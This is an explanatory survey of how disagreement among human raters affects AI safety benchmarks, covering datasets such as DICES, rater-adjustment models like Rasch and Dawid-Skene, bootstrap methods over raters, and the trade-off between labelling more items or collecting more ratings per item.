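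Repeating a question about one item can't show whether the item is difficult or the rater is unusual. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people judging whether a lack of vitamin D can raise the risk of bone fractures. One answers "true" both times and the other "false" both times, so neither answer is a slip. The claim may be confusing, or the second person may know little medicine. The cause is probably the person if they also disagree with the other raters on most other medical claims, and probably the wording if the two differ only on this one.

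If raters agree more after a rule is rewritten, that doesn't prove the old rule was merely unclear, since they can apply a crude new rule consistently even if they think it is silly. To check, a team can ask raters both whether a response breaks the rule and whether they themselves think it could cause harm. Oesterling and colleagues add that clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values, which makes it hard to separate ambiguity from differing values.

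Asking raters for their reasons is the most direct test, but it adds a lot of work. Oesterling and colleagues also cite psychological research showing that people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision. Stated reasons are still useful for finding misread instructions, since a rater who writes "the user was being racist" has plainly judged the user.

### Should a benchmark remove disagreement or keep it?

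Benchmark developers disagree about whether low agreement is a problem to fix or a real difference of view. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had built safety benchmarks. One, who works on mental health, treated low agreement as an obstacle and had put the project's experts through training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling. This developer said that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what harm is. Another, with more than ten years in evaluation, called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity" and wanted the field to work harder on it. A third, who works on pluralism, saw low agreement as a sign that safety is subjective. Stereotypes differ between parts of the world, for example, and this developer wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of views. The interviews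 can't show how common either position is, because there were only five and the researchers recruited mostly through their own contacts.

One argument for using a single label is that a chatbot has to either answer a request or refuse it, and its developer needs to know whether the answer breaks the rules. The benchmark therefore has to apply some policy, and if the policy is written down, outsiders can read it and object to it. On this view, disagreement between raters under a written policy is an error, because it means they are applying the policy inconsistently.

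The weakness of this argument is that few guidelines are detailed enough to settle the contested items. The gold label on those items comes from a vote among whoever the team hired, and a label decided 2–1 looks as if the guidelines had settled it. The people a response would hurt can also be outvoted if they are a minority of the panel.

The case for keeping the distribution (the share of raters who chose each label) is that some disagreement remains even with many raters. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement there persisted as more ratings came in, and noise could not explain all of it. If people would split 60–40 over a response however many were asked, a single label leaves out information about that response.

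A distribution of labels contains mistakes as well as opinions. It also describes the people in the pool, so choosing the pool is a policy decision. Anyone deciding whether to release a model still needs a cut-off. Chew and colleagues propose a statistical check of whether a task behaves as if it had one correct answer for everyone or a different one for each person, which can help a team decide whether to combine the labels.

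A team can serve both purposes by publishing every rater's label along with a gold label derived by a stated rule. Users who disagree with the rule can then apply their own.

### What 123 raters showed

The best evidence on how people disagree about chatbot safety comes from *DICES Dataset* (2023), in which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, on harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. A "yes" to any question counted as an "unsafe" verdict from that rater.

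The team later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 gave 36,400 verdicts, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A trust-and-safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The majority of the 104 disagreed with the expert label on 34% of conversations. On 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the majority "safe", and on 4% the reverse.

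These experts write the raters' guidelines, so the gap may exist partly because they know the rules better and partly because they are more cautious. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, looked for differences between groups in the same data. They measured agreement within a group using Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement between its members and everyone else using a similar statistic. Dividing the first by the second gives an index of about 1 when group membership makes no difference. To test whether a result could be due to chance, they shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times and counted how often a random group gave a value at least as extreme.

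Neither age nor gender mattered alone, but some combinations of race and gender did.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

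White men agreed with each other partly because they said "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", while the whole pool said it about twice as often. Asian women agreed with each other less than with people outside their group, so one Asian woman on a panel could not have represented the views of the rest.

Agreement is low in every row. Even the group with the highest agreement has an alpha of only 0.24, so most of the disagreement is between people of the same race and gender. The group differences are also uncertain. Only the index for White men and the agreement of Latine women with everyone else remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The index also doesn't show which group is right.

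Demographic differences also depend on the task. In a second dataset, D3, over 4,000 people from 21 countries judged how offensive social media posts were, and their judgments varied with both region and age.

A panel of three raters could have shown almost none of this. Suppose a third of people would call a conversation unsafe. Three random raters will all call it safe 30% of the time, and it will look uncontroversial. If they split 2–1, the 95% interval for the share of people who agree with the majority runs from 9% to 99%. If a third of 104 raters call it unsafe, the interval for that share is about 24% to 42%. Measuring agreement within a group requires at least two raters from that group, so comparing the ten combinations of race and gender in DICES takes at least 20 raters and realistically far more.

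### Inferring each rater's working rules

Oesterling and colleagues tried to find out why people disagree without asking them. Their method works as follows:

1. An AI model notes which of a fixed list of concepts appear in each text, such as a mention of weapons or a chatbot changing the subject.
2. For each rater, a program finds short rules that predict the rater's "unsafe" labels, for example "the user spreads a falsehood and the chatbot changes the subject".
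3. The team compares the rules of different raters, or one rater's rules with those inferred from the expert labels.

The main validation used model judges rather than people. On new texts, the rules reproduced 71% to 83% of five AI models' labels but missed 22% to 53% of the texts those models had labeled unsafe. The method also recovered the difference between two copies of a model when the team instructed one to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe.

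In the DICES data, some human raters seemed to label a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues classify the first pattern as a misreading of the task and the other two as gaps in the policy.

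That classification is plausible, but the labels can't establish it. A rater who marks a chatbot's reply to a racist user as unsafe may have judged the user, or may think that a friendly reply to racism is itself harmful. Showing the rater a similar conversation in which the chatbot clearly objects would help tell these apart. If the label is still "unsafe", the rater is probably judging the user.

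The analysis also included the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so some of the inferred rules may describe people who weren't paying attention. Differences between groups are even harder to interpret, because the paper's examples come from single conversations. In one, millennials but not older raters objected when a chatbot responded warmly to a user who thought the Earth was flat, then changed the subject. Oesterling and colleagues make no causal claim about identity and values, and acknowledge that their method shows what people disagree about but not why.

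### Combining the labels

Majority vote needs no model of the raters, but it does nothing to correct for a lenient or strict panel.

**Rasch models** adjust for how readily each rater uses the stronger labels. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply one to a collection of 50,070 social media comments, on which 11,143 people answered ten questions about hatefulness. For each step up the answer scale, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", the model is

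log(P(higher answer) / P(lower answer)) = θ − δ − α − τ

where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ how hard it is to say yes to the question, α the rater's severity and τ the height of that step. A "severe" rater here is one who is reluctant to call things hateful. If a rater with α = 0 has a 50% chance of giving the higher answer, one with α = 1.1 has a 25% chance. The program estimates all the terms together, so a comment doesn't get a low score just because reluctant people rated it. This works only if raters share enough items, directly or through other raters. Otherwise a reluctant rater looks the same as a mild set of comments. (The new results in the paper concern AI models, and all nine that it examines most closely called comments hateful more readily than the median person did.)

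A Rasch model assumes that raters differ only in where they draw the line. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater found stigma in 66.7% of items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the two existing raters. The new rater's agreement with them was very low (Gwet's AC1 of 0.08 and 0.11). If these rates refer to the same items, a new rater who only drew the line lower would have flagged everything the others flagged and more, and AC1 could have reached 0.27 with one and 0.17 with the other. The new rater was therefore also flagging different items, which adjusting for each rater's severity can't correct.

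**Soft labels** record the share of raters who chose each answer. If 60% of raters say "unsafe" and the rest say "safe", the soft label is 0.6 unsafe and 0.4 safe, and the benchmark measures how far a model's probabilities are from it. One common measure, the Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute differences. A model that gives 0.9 unsafe and 0.1 safe is off by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, although it would be marked correct against a majority label.

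Soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each answer, need many raters. With three raters, the only possible shares are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so even a model that predicted the true 60–40 split exactly would differ from the raters' shares by 0.46 on average, summed over both answers. With 104 raters, that difference falls to about 0.08.

### How Dawid-Skene can mark down a correct minority

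The Dawid-Skene method, which Huang and colleagues used to estimate the reliability of preference raters, gives more weight to raters who seem to make fewer errors. Suppose three people label 100 responses, of which 60 are harmless, 20 contain open threats, and 20 recommend a dangerous combination of medicines. All three recognise the threats, but only Carla, a pharmacist, recognises the dangerous combinations, which Ana and Ben label safe.

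1. The method starts from the majority labels, which make 20 responses unsafe and 80 safe.
2. It compares each rater with these labels. Ana and Ben appear perfect. Carla appears to have called 20 of 80 safe responses unsafe, a false-alarm rate of 25%.
3. It recalculates the probability that each response is unsafe. For "unsafe", it multiplies the overall share of unsafe responses by the probability of each rater's label if the response were unsafe. It does the same for "safe" and compares the two products. Ana and Ben supposedly never miss an unsafe response, so the dangerous combinations stay "safe".
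4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, but nothing changes any more.

Carla was right every time, but the method estimates that she is the least reliable rater. It assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so when Ana and Ben make the same mistake, their agreement counts as strong evidence that they are right. More responses of the same kind wouldn't help, because these estimates already fit the pattern of labels exactly.

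Majority vote gets the same 20 responses wrong, but Dawid-Skene also discounts Carla's later votes. Suppose the method allows Ana and Ben an error rate of 2%, and on a new response Ben and Carla say "unsafe" while Ana says "safe". Ana's and Ben's votes cancel out. With 20% of responses unsafe and Carla's supposed false-alarm rate of 25%, the odds of "unsafe" are

(0.2 / 0.8) × (1 / 0.25) = 1

or 50%. If the method had given Carla the same 2% error rate as the others, the probability would be 92%. A simple majority would call the response unsafe.

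*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes a tool that calculates reliability partly from how often raters agree with themselves on repeated items. This would reduce Carla's penalty because she is consistent, but Ana and Ben are consistent too. A better safeguard is to estimate each rater's errors from responses that an outside expert has checked.

### Stable rankings and correct ones

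Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, use a model of rater errors like Dawid-Skene's, but keep the probability of each label instead of choosing one. A response that is 70% likely to be correct, 20% partly correct and 10% incorrect gets 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8 points. They then remove raters at random and check how much the ranking of AI models changes.

Their main test uses human judgments from MT-Bench, in which 65 people compared six chatbots' answers. Raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses, and pairs of raters agreed 53.0% of the time. These figures probably understate how much people agreed. The original raters chose between two answers, and Bonagiri and colleagues then labelled each answer correct if it won, partly correct if it tied and incorrect if it lost. An average answer that beats a weak one and loses to a strong one therefore counts as disputed, even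 if everyone would have made the same choices.

| Method | Rank variation, MT-Bench (65 raters) | Rank variation, medical summaries (2 raters) | Score error, simulation with 3 labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| majority vote | 0.259 | 0.503 | 0.0048 |
| Dawid-Skene, single labels | 0.223 | 0.503 | 0.0036 |
| STABLEVAL | 0.197 | 0.587 | 0.0057 |

The first two columns show how much a model's rank typically varied as raters dropped out. STABLEVAL produced the most stable ranking on MT-Bench, although all three methods ranked the six chatbots the same when they used every rater. STABLEVAL's ranking was the least stable on the medical summaries, which had only two raters.

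The last column gives the mean squared error in simulations where the true scores were known. With three labels per item, a common number in safety benchmarks, STABLEVAL's scores were further from the truth than a majority vote's, though its rankings were slightly more stable. With five or more labels, its error was smaller than the majority vote's, but Dawid-Skene's was always the smallest of the three.

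A ranking can be stable without being accurate. Alphabetical order, for example, would stay the same whichever raters were removed. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that a stable ranking can still be biased and that modelling raters' errors can hide real minority views. Removing raters also tests only whether a result depends on particular members of one pool. If another 104 people like those in DICES judged its conversations, most of the majority labels would probably stay the same and still differ from the experts' labels on about a third of the conversations.

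## Testing whether a conclusion would survive different raters

A team that publishes a harm rate or a ranking usually wants it to hold beyond the few people who did the rating. If the data show who gave each rating, the team can estimate how much the result depends on those people, and it doesn't need to hire new raters to do so.

### The uncertainty of one score

In a crossed design, every rater labels every item. If the score is the average of all the ratings, its variance is

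V(items) / N + V(raters) / R + V(rest) / (N × R)

where the three variances are the ones used for the ICC in section 3. The square root is the score's standard error.

Suppose three raters label 1,000 responses, the harm rate is 20%, and individual raters' harm rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. A yes-or-no label with a 20% rate has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. An ordinary confidence interval treats all of this as variance between items, which gives a standard error of

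√(0.16 / 1,000) = 0.013

or 1.3 points. Adding the raters gives

√(0.16 / 1,000 + 0.10² / 3) = 0.059

or 5.9 points. (Part of the 0.16 really belongs to the other two terms, but moving it there changes the result by less than 0.1 points.) With 10,000 responses the standard error would still be 5.8 points.

The usual multiplier for a 95% interval is 1.96, which here gives a range from 8% to 32%. That multiplier is right only if the 0.10 comes from a reliable source, such as an earlier study with many raters. Suppose a team instead estimates it from its own three raters, who might have called 10%, 20% and 30% of responses harmful. The team then needs a multiplier of 4.30, from the t distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the interval runs from 0 to 45%. The multiplier falls to 2.78 with five raters and 2.26 with ten.

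In a nested design, each item or batch of items has its own raters. If the team splits the 1,000 responses into 50 batches of 20 and gives each batch to a different trio, there are 150 raters (R = 150). Differences between raters then contribute a standard error of only 0.8 points, and the total standard error is about 1.5. But when a trio labels more responses harmful, the team can't tell whether the trio is strict or its batch contains more harmful responses.

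The formula also assumes that raters share the work equally. If one person supplies 70% of the ratings and two others 15% each, the effective number of raters is

1 / (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²) = 1.9

In many datasets, raters labelled different but overlapping sets of items, so the data are neither fully crossed nor fully nested. A crossed random-effects model can still estimate the variances by giving each item and each rater its own adjustment. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses such a model for ratings of dialogues, and *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) combines this approach with raters' demographics to study safety ratings.

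### When the same raters score both models

As section 1 noted, most of a rater's strictness cancels when the same three people rate models A and B. What remains is disagreement about the size of the gap. Suppose the gap varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 0.04. The raters' contribution to the standard error of the difference is then

0.04 / √3 = 0.023

or 2.3 points. If a different trio had rated each model, it would have been 8.2 points.

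Sharing raters therefore makes a ranking reliable when the models are far apart and the raters react to them in much the same way, but not when the lead is only a few points. If the 0.04 is itself an estimate from three raters, the lead has to exceed about 10 points (2.3 × 4.30) before the interval excludes zero, even with unlimited items. Unanimity among so few raters is also weak evidence. If two models were equally harmful, three raters would all favour the same one a quarter of the time by chance. It takes six raters to bring that below 5%.

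Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured the benefit of shared raters in machine translation. Professional translators, three per document, had marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. The team simulated smaller studies from these ratings and counted how often every significant difference between systems in one study had the same direction in another. For English–German, giving all systems' translations of a document to the same person roughly doubled that rate compared with unrestricted assignment. For English–Chinese, rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread could make up for unrestricted assignment, so rescaling is worth trying when the ratings already exist.

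In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), having the same people rate every model was not enough to show that the differences between models would hold with other raters. The study is not a safety benchmark, but it has a rare, fully crossed design, in which all three raters scored every summary. They rated emoji summaries by eight models for 290 Bangla sentences, on a scale from 1 to 5. A conventional test, which treats the sentences as the sample, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. A test that treated the raters as the sample found none.

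The best and worst models were 0.34 points apart. Based on the published variances, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 0.04 points if the result is meant to cover only these three raters, and about 0.22 if they are treated as a sample from a wider population. All three raters ranked the two models in the same order for only 5 of the 28 pairs, fewer than the 7 expected from three random rankings. Length partly explains the disagreement. One rater's ranking of the models closely followed the number of emojis (a correlation of 0.95), while another's had a weak negative correlation with it (−0.26).

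### Resampling raters as well as items

The variance formula works for averages. Many benchmarks take a majority vote first or score models by accuracy against gold labels, and then a bootstrap is easier. Pandita and colleagues compare three ways of redrawing the data:

| Scheme | What it redraws | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| S1, items and raters | items, then one panel of raters for all of them | every rater labelled every item |
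| S2, raters within items | items, then a separate set of raters for each item | one person's labels on different items are unrelated |
| S3, batches | batches, then items and raters within each batch | one group of raters labelled each batch, and batches are equal in size |

Most people who resample ratings use something like S2, since it needs no rater identifiers. It treats a strict rater's 350 labels as if 350 different people had given them.

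Pandita and colleagues tested how much this matters using the simulation from section 1, which compares a good model (A) with a version (B) that has a fixed share of its labels changed at random. The p-value is how often a lead at least as large as A's would appear if the two models' labels were shuffled together.

On DICES, with 30% of B's labels altered and 5,000 ratings (125 conversations with 40 ratings each), the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when the simulation tracked raters across items and 0.019 when it didn't. Both are below 0.05, so a team would have drawn the same conclusion either way. With only 20% of the labels altered, the two methods led to different conclusions. When the simulation ignored rater identity, 25,000 ratings were enough to tell the models apart on accuracy, but when it tracked raters, even 50,000 were not.

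For the social media comments in section 1, the budget rose fivefold between S2 and S3, from 500 ratings to 2,500. The best design in both had one rating per comment. With batches of 20, one person labels the whole batch, so 500 ratings come from only 25 draws of a rater. The simulation tried only a few budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the real increase could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold.

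Pandita and colleagues also cut DICES to five raters and repeated the analysis. They show the results only as plots, and say the p-values behaved much like those for the social media comments, perhaps because both datasets have few raters. The comparison they discuss uses S2, which doesn't track raters across items, so it isn't evidence that five raters are enough. A simulated panel of 100 drawn from five people repeats each of them about 20 times and leaves out any views that the other 118 raters might have added.

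Small pools also make the bootstrap understate uncertainty. Redrawing R raters from a pool of R reproduces, on average, only (R − 1)/R of the variance that raters contribute to a mean score, which is 80% with five raters and 67% with three. A team can scale the rater variance back up, but an estimate based on three people is still uncertain.

### Rankings that changed

There seem to be very few published cases in which new human raters relabelled a safety benchmark and its ranking of models changed. That is weak evidence about how stable these rankings are, because few teams pay to label a finished benchmark again and few publish the ratings that would let others check. The clearest reversals come from related kinds of benchmark.

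Leaving out one rater was enough to change the winner in two of three cases for Sadab and Sakhawat. (Their abstract says that it changed every time, but their table shows otherwise.)

| Raters | Top model | Rank of Claude 3 Haiku, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| all three | Gemma 3 27B | 3 |
| without the first | Claude 3 Haiku | 1 |
| without the second | Gemma 3 27B | 4 |
| without the third | Mistral Large | 8 |

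Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ranking. In the two removed votes, one version of GPT-4 had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, that version overtook another version of GPT-4 to take first place.

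This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never have that effect. The result shows that the top two models were practically tied, which is common at the top of a ranking. In a dataset of NBA basketball results, the same method swapped the top two teams by removing 17 of 109,892 games. MT-bench was sturdier, and changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert raters and carefully designed questions explain this. But MT-bench compares only six models, so its top two may simply have been further apart. The method also removes individual votes, so testing whether a ranking depends on particular people would require removing everything one person contributed.

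The largest reversal from relabelling was on POPE, which tests whether models that read images claim to see objects that aren't there. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel POPE's 500 images by consensus, and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels and 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong. Among 17 models, InternVL2.5-26B fell from 1st to 10th and InternVL2.5-78B rose from 12th to 2nd. The original labels had favoured models that readily say "yes", and the 26B model said it on 54% of questions, compared with 44% for the 78B model.

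Only 1.4 points had separated 1st place from 12th, so a modest bias in the labels could rearrange most of the table. Neuhaus and Hein also removed questions they found ambiguous, including 13.8% of those with the answer "yes", so some of the change comes from the different set of questions. Two people decided the new labels together, and a third might have called different cases ambiguous.

A reversal can depend on even fewer judgments. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a cheap model judge, JEV, with OpenAI's GPT-6. On 240 answers from HaluEval, a test of spotting invented facts, JEV led by 0.8 points with the original labels. One team member then relabelled the disputed answers without seeing the old labels or the judges' verdicts, and with the new labels JEV trailed by 2.5 points. The judges disagreed on only ten answers, and JEV was right on six of them by the original labels and two by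 the new ones. On JudgeBench, a harder test where GPT-6 led by 14.6 points, the same person's corrections widened the lead to 16.0.

That person relabelled only answers that at least one judge had got wrong, plus a few controls. This is fair for comparing two judges, because an answer on which both gave the same verdict counts equally for both, whatever its label. But it is unfair for a developer to recheck only its own model's failures, because, like the recheck in section 5, this can only raise the score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed 1,420 failures of its own filter for harmful prompts and concluded that 77% of the harmful prompts the filter had apparently missed were mislabelled. Some probably were, but rival filters would need the same review before anyone could rank them on the new labels.

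Most of the evidence for safety benchmarks comes from replacing or adjusting a model judge. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) used a second judge to relabel the responses of 16 small models to HarmBench and Simple Safety Tests. The two judges mostly agreed on clear cases, but their remaining disagreements made the rankings unstable. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 wordings of a judge's instructions on six models. The safest and least safe models almost never changed places, but some of those in the middle did. Using different human raters would probably have a similar effect, since small changes in the labels can reorder models with nearly equal harm rates.

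Changing many labels doesn't necessarily change a ranking. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new annotators disagreed with the original labels on about 27% of prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset. If such changes shift every model's score equally, the ranking stays the same. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), removing mislabelled images left the ranking of 34 image-recognition models by top-5 accuracy unchanged, although the ranking changed drastically on the subset of images with corrected labels.

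### Rankings that held

In two of the datasets that Bonagiri and colleagues examined, removing raters at random never changed the ranking of systems. In one, ConvAbuse, eight people judged how abusive conversations with chatbots were, and they were unanimous on 78.4% of items. In the other, 169 raters checked summaries for factual errors. But each dataset compared only two systems, so the order could change in only one way.

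*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) has a wider margin. Four raters scored consultations by an AI system and by human audiologists on the same simulated cases. The AI scored higher in 107 of 115 comparisons. Each rater made at least 26 comparisons, so even if all eight exceptions came from one rater, that rater still favoured the AI at least 18 times. The AI would still be ahead if any one rater were left out.

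The paper reports a p-value below 10⁻²⁰ for this result, from a test that treats the 115 comparisons as independent. But the comparisons came from only four raters, all of whom preferred the AI. If raters were equally likely to prefer either side, four of them would all prefer the same side one time in eight. The p-value therefore doesn't show that the result would hold for other raters, though it may well.

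### A procedure for a benchmark with identifiers

1. Calculate every model's score from each rater's labels alone, and publish the table.
2. Leave out one rater at a time, recalculate the gold labels and scores, and note which models change places. With three raters, the two who remain will sometimes tie, so use average ratings or fix a rule for ties beforehand.
3. Draw R raters and N prompts at random with replacement. Keep all models' responses to a prompt together, and use the same drawn raters throughout. If separate groups labelled separate batches, draw batches first, as in S3.
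4. Recalculate the gold labels and the ranking, and repeat at least 1,000 times.
5. For each pair of neighbouring models, report the share of draws in which their order held, next to the number of raters.

Passing these tests means little when there are only three raters. Suppose they rate model B as more harmful than model A by 6, 4 and −1 points, an average of 3. Leaving out any one rater gives an average of 1.5, 2.5 or 5 points, so A still ranks as less harmful each time. If the team redraws only the raters, the order reverses in one of the 27 possible draws, the one that picks the third rater every time. The team could report that its ranking held in 96% of draws, even though the 95% interval for the average gap, using the multiplier of 4.30, runs from −6 to 12 points.

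So a team with few raters should publish this interval as well as the bootstrap result. Leave-one-out is still useful, because a ranking that fails it is fragile.

### When no identifiers were released

The authors may still have the rater codes, so the first step is to ask for them. If the codes are unavailable, the options depend on what the file contains.

If a benchmark has several labels per item but no codes identifying the raters, a reader can resample labels within items, as S2 does. This usually understates the uncertainty because it leaves out each rater's habits. A lead that disappears under S2 would therefore almost certainly disappear if the resampling also tracked raters.

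If the paper reports the number of raters, a reader can work out how much they would have to differ to undo the result. With three raters who each scored both models, a lead of 5 points stops being significant once the gap varies between raters with a standard deviation above

5 × √3 / 1.96 = 4.4 points

even if there are unlimited items. The reader can compare this with the variation in a similar dataset that does have identifiers, such as DICES, where Aroyo and colleagues gave every rater a unique code. If raters there differ by more than 4.4 points in the gaps they see, the lead is doubtful.

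If a dataset includes only gold labels and vote counts, readers can use the 2–1 votes to estimate how much the ranking could change. Suppose model A gave 30 fewer harmful responses than model B out of 1,000 each. If only 20 labels across both models came from 2–1 votes, switching all of them against A would still leave it ahead. If 200 did, a new panel of raters could plausibly erase A's lead.

If the file contains only gold labels, testing whether the conclusion would survive different raters requires new ratings. Six or more new people could each label the same random sample of both models' responses, which would give a separate estimate of the gap between the models for each rater. The sample has to be random, because a sample of disputed responses would exaggerate how much raters differ.

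## Choosing between more items and more raters

A budget of 3,000 ratings can cover 3,000 responses once, 1,000 responses three times or 100 responses thirty times. Published recommendations range from a single rating per item to dozens. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers wanting to measure different things, and from confusing the number of ratings per item (K) with the number of people (R).

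### Where three to five ratings comes from

Benchmark builders often collect three to five ratings per item. *Forest vs Tree* traces this habit to a study of labels for machine learning in general, not for evaluation. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid online workers to rate 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive they were. On average, it took the mean of four workers' ratings to match one expert, but the number ranged from two for anger to nine for surprise, and even ten workers didn't match an expert on fear.

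Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the ratings. On five of the seven scales, the program did better when trained on labels from one worker per headline than on labels from one expert. The researchers suggest this was because several workers had contributed to each set of labels, so no single person's habits dominated. This supports using more people rather than collecting more ratings per item. Neither experiment tested how many ratings it takes to tell two models apart.

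### The simulator in *Forest vs Tree*

*Forest vs Tree* describes a simulator for choosing between more items and more raters. In the simulator, both the models and the raters choose a label for each item.

1. For each of N items, draw the shares of people who would choose each label, such as 70% "safe", 20% "unsafe" and 10% "unsure". The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way to draw random shares that add up to 1), fitted to a real dataset.
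2. Draw K human ratings from these shares.
3. Draw K outputs for model A from the same shares, so that A answers as people do.
4. For model B, mix the shares with random noise: (1 − ε) × shares + ε × noise. With ε = 0.3, B follows the noise 30% of the time. Draw K outputs.
5. Score both models against the human ratings and record A's lead.
6. Repeat 1,000 times. Then do the same with two equal models, whose outputs come from A's or B's shares by the toss of a coin. The p-value is how often equal models produce a lead at least as large.

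The team ran this for budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and for K from 1 to 500. They used the toxicity comments, DICES and D3 from earlier sections, plus two questions about 2,000 tweets on jobs. The table gives the smallest budget that reached p ≤ 0.05 with ε = 0.3, and the best K at that budget. Accuracy compares majority votes, while the Manhattan distance compares the share of ratings each label received.

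| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings | K | Manhattan distance: ratings | K | Items (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| D3 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| jobs, 5 labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| jobs, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten ratings per item.

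These designs have too few items to copy, between one and eight, as the last column (the budget divided by K) shows. That is enough in the simulator because it adds the same proportion of noise to B on every item, so any handful will reveal the difference. Real models tend to fail on particular kinds of prompt, and eight items couldn't cover every hazard category in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. The team also hasn't tested its recommendations on newly collected ratings because, it says, collecting them would have exceeded its budget.

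### Why the measure changes the answer

For the toxicity data, *Forest vs Tree* also shows how often A came out ahead when 2,500 ratings were divided in different ways.

| K | N | A ahead on accuracy | A ahead on Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

With many outputs per item, the majority vote removes most of B's noise, and both models end up with the label most people would choose. Having fewer items also makes the remaining difference harder to detect. At 250 ratings per item, A probably tied many of the comparisons it didn't win.

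When models are compared on accuracy, more items are better than more raters, even if each model gives only one label per item. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Don't Label Twice* for two models that sort items into two classes. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time. Label errors shrink the better model's measured lead to 60% of its true size. A majority of three raters is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the measured lead to 79% of its true size, 1.32 times the lead with single ratings. But the same budget covers a third as many items, which makes chance variation √3 = 1.73 times as large. Three raters never increase the measured lead by more than a factor of 1.5, so single ratings are always better in this setting.

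The proof covers large budgets, and a computer search of nearly five billion combinations found no counterexample for smaller budgets. The proof assumes that people label independently and that the right answer is the one most of the population would give. Dorner and Hardt name three exceptions: errors in the labels may favour the worse model, voting may improve the labels mainly where better labels help the better model, or new items may be expensive. The first could easily happen in safety work, for example if raters and the worse model overlook the same danger.

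A measure based on the full distribution gains more from extra ratings. Suppose 60% of people would call a response unsafe. Model A predicts 60%, and model B predicts 50%. With unlimited raters, model A's Manhattan distance from the human shares would be 0, and model B's would be 0.20.

| Ratings of the response | A's expected distance | B's expected distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
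| 30 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With three ratings per item, a perfect model looks almost as bad as the other model. Because a distance can't be negative, random error in the human shares increases the measured distance on most items, and averaging over more items doesn't remove this error. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) gives the corresponding rule for squared distances, which is that the expected error in an item's shares is proportional to 1/K, where K is the number of ratings per item.

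A team that only wants to know which model is closer to human opinion can use few ratings per item, because even a small gap between models can be detected with enough items. In the toxicity simulation, model A scored better on Manhattan distance about as often with one rating per item as with 250. A team needs many ratings per item to measure *how close* a model is to human opinion, or to find which responses divide people.

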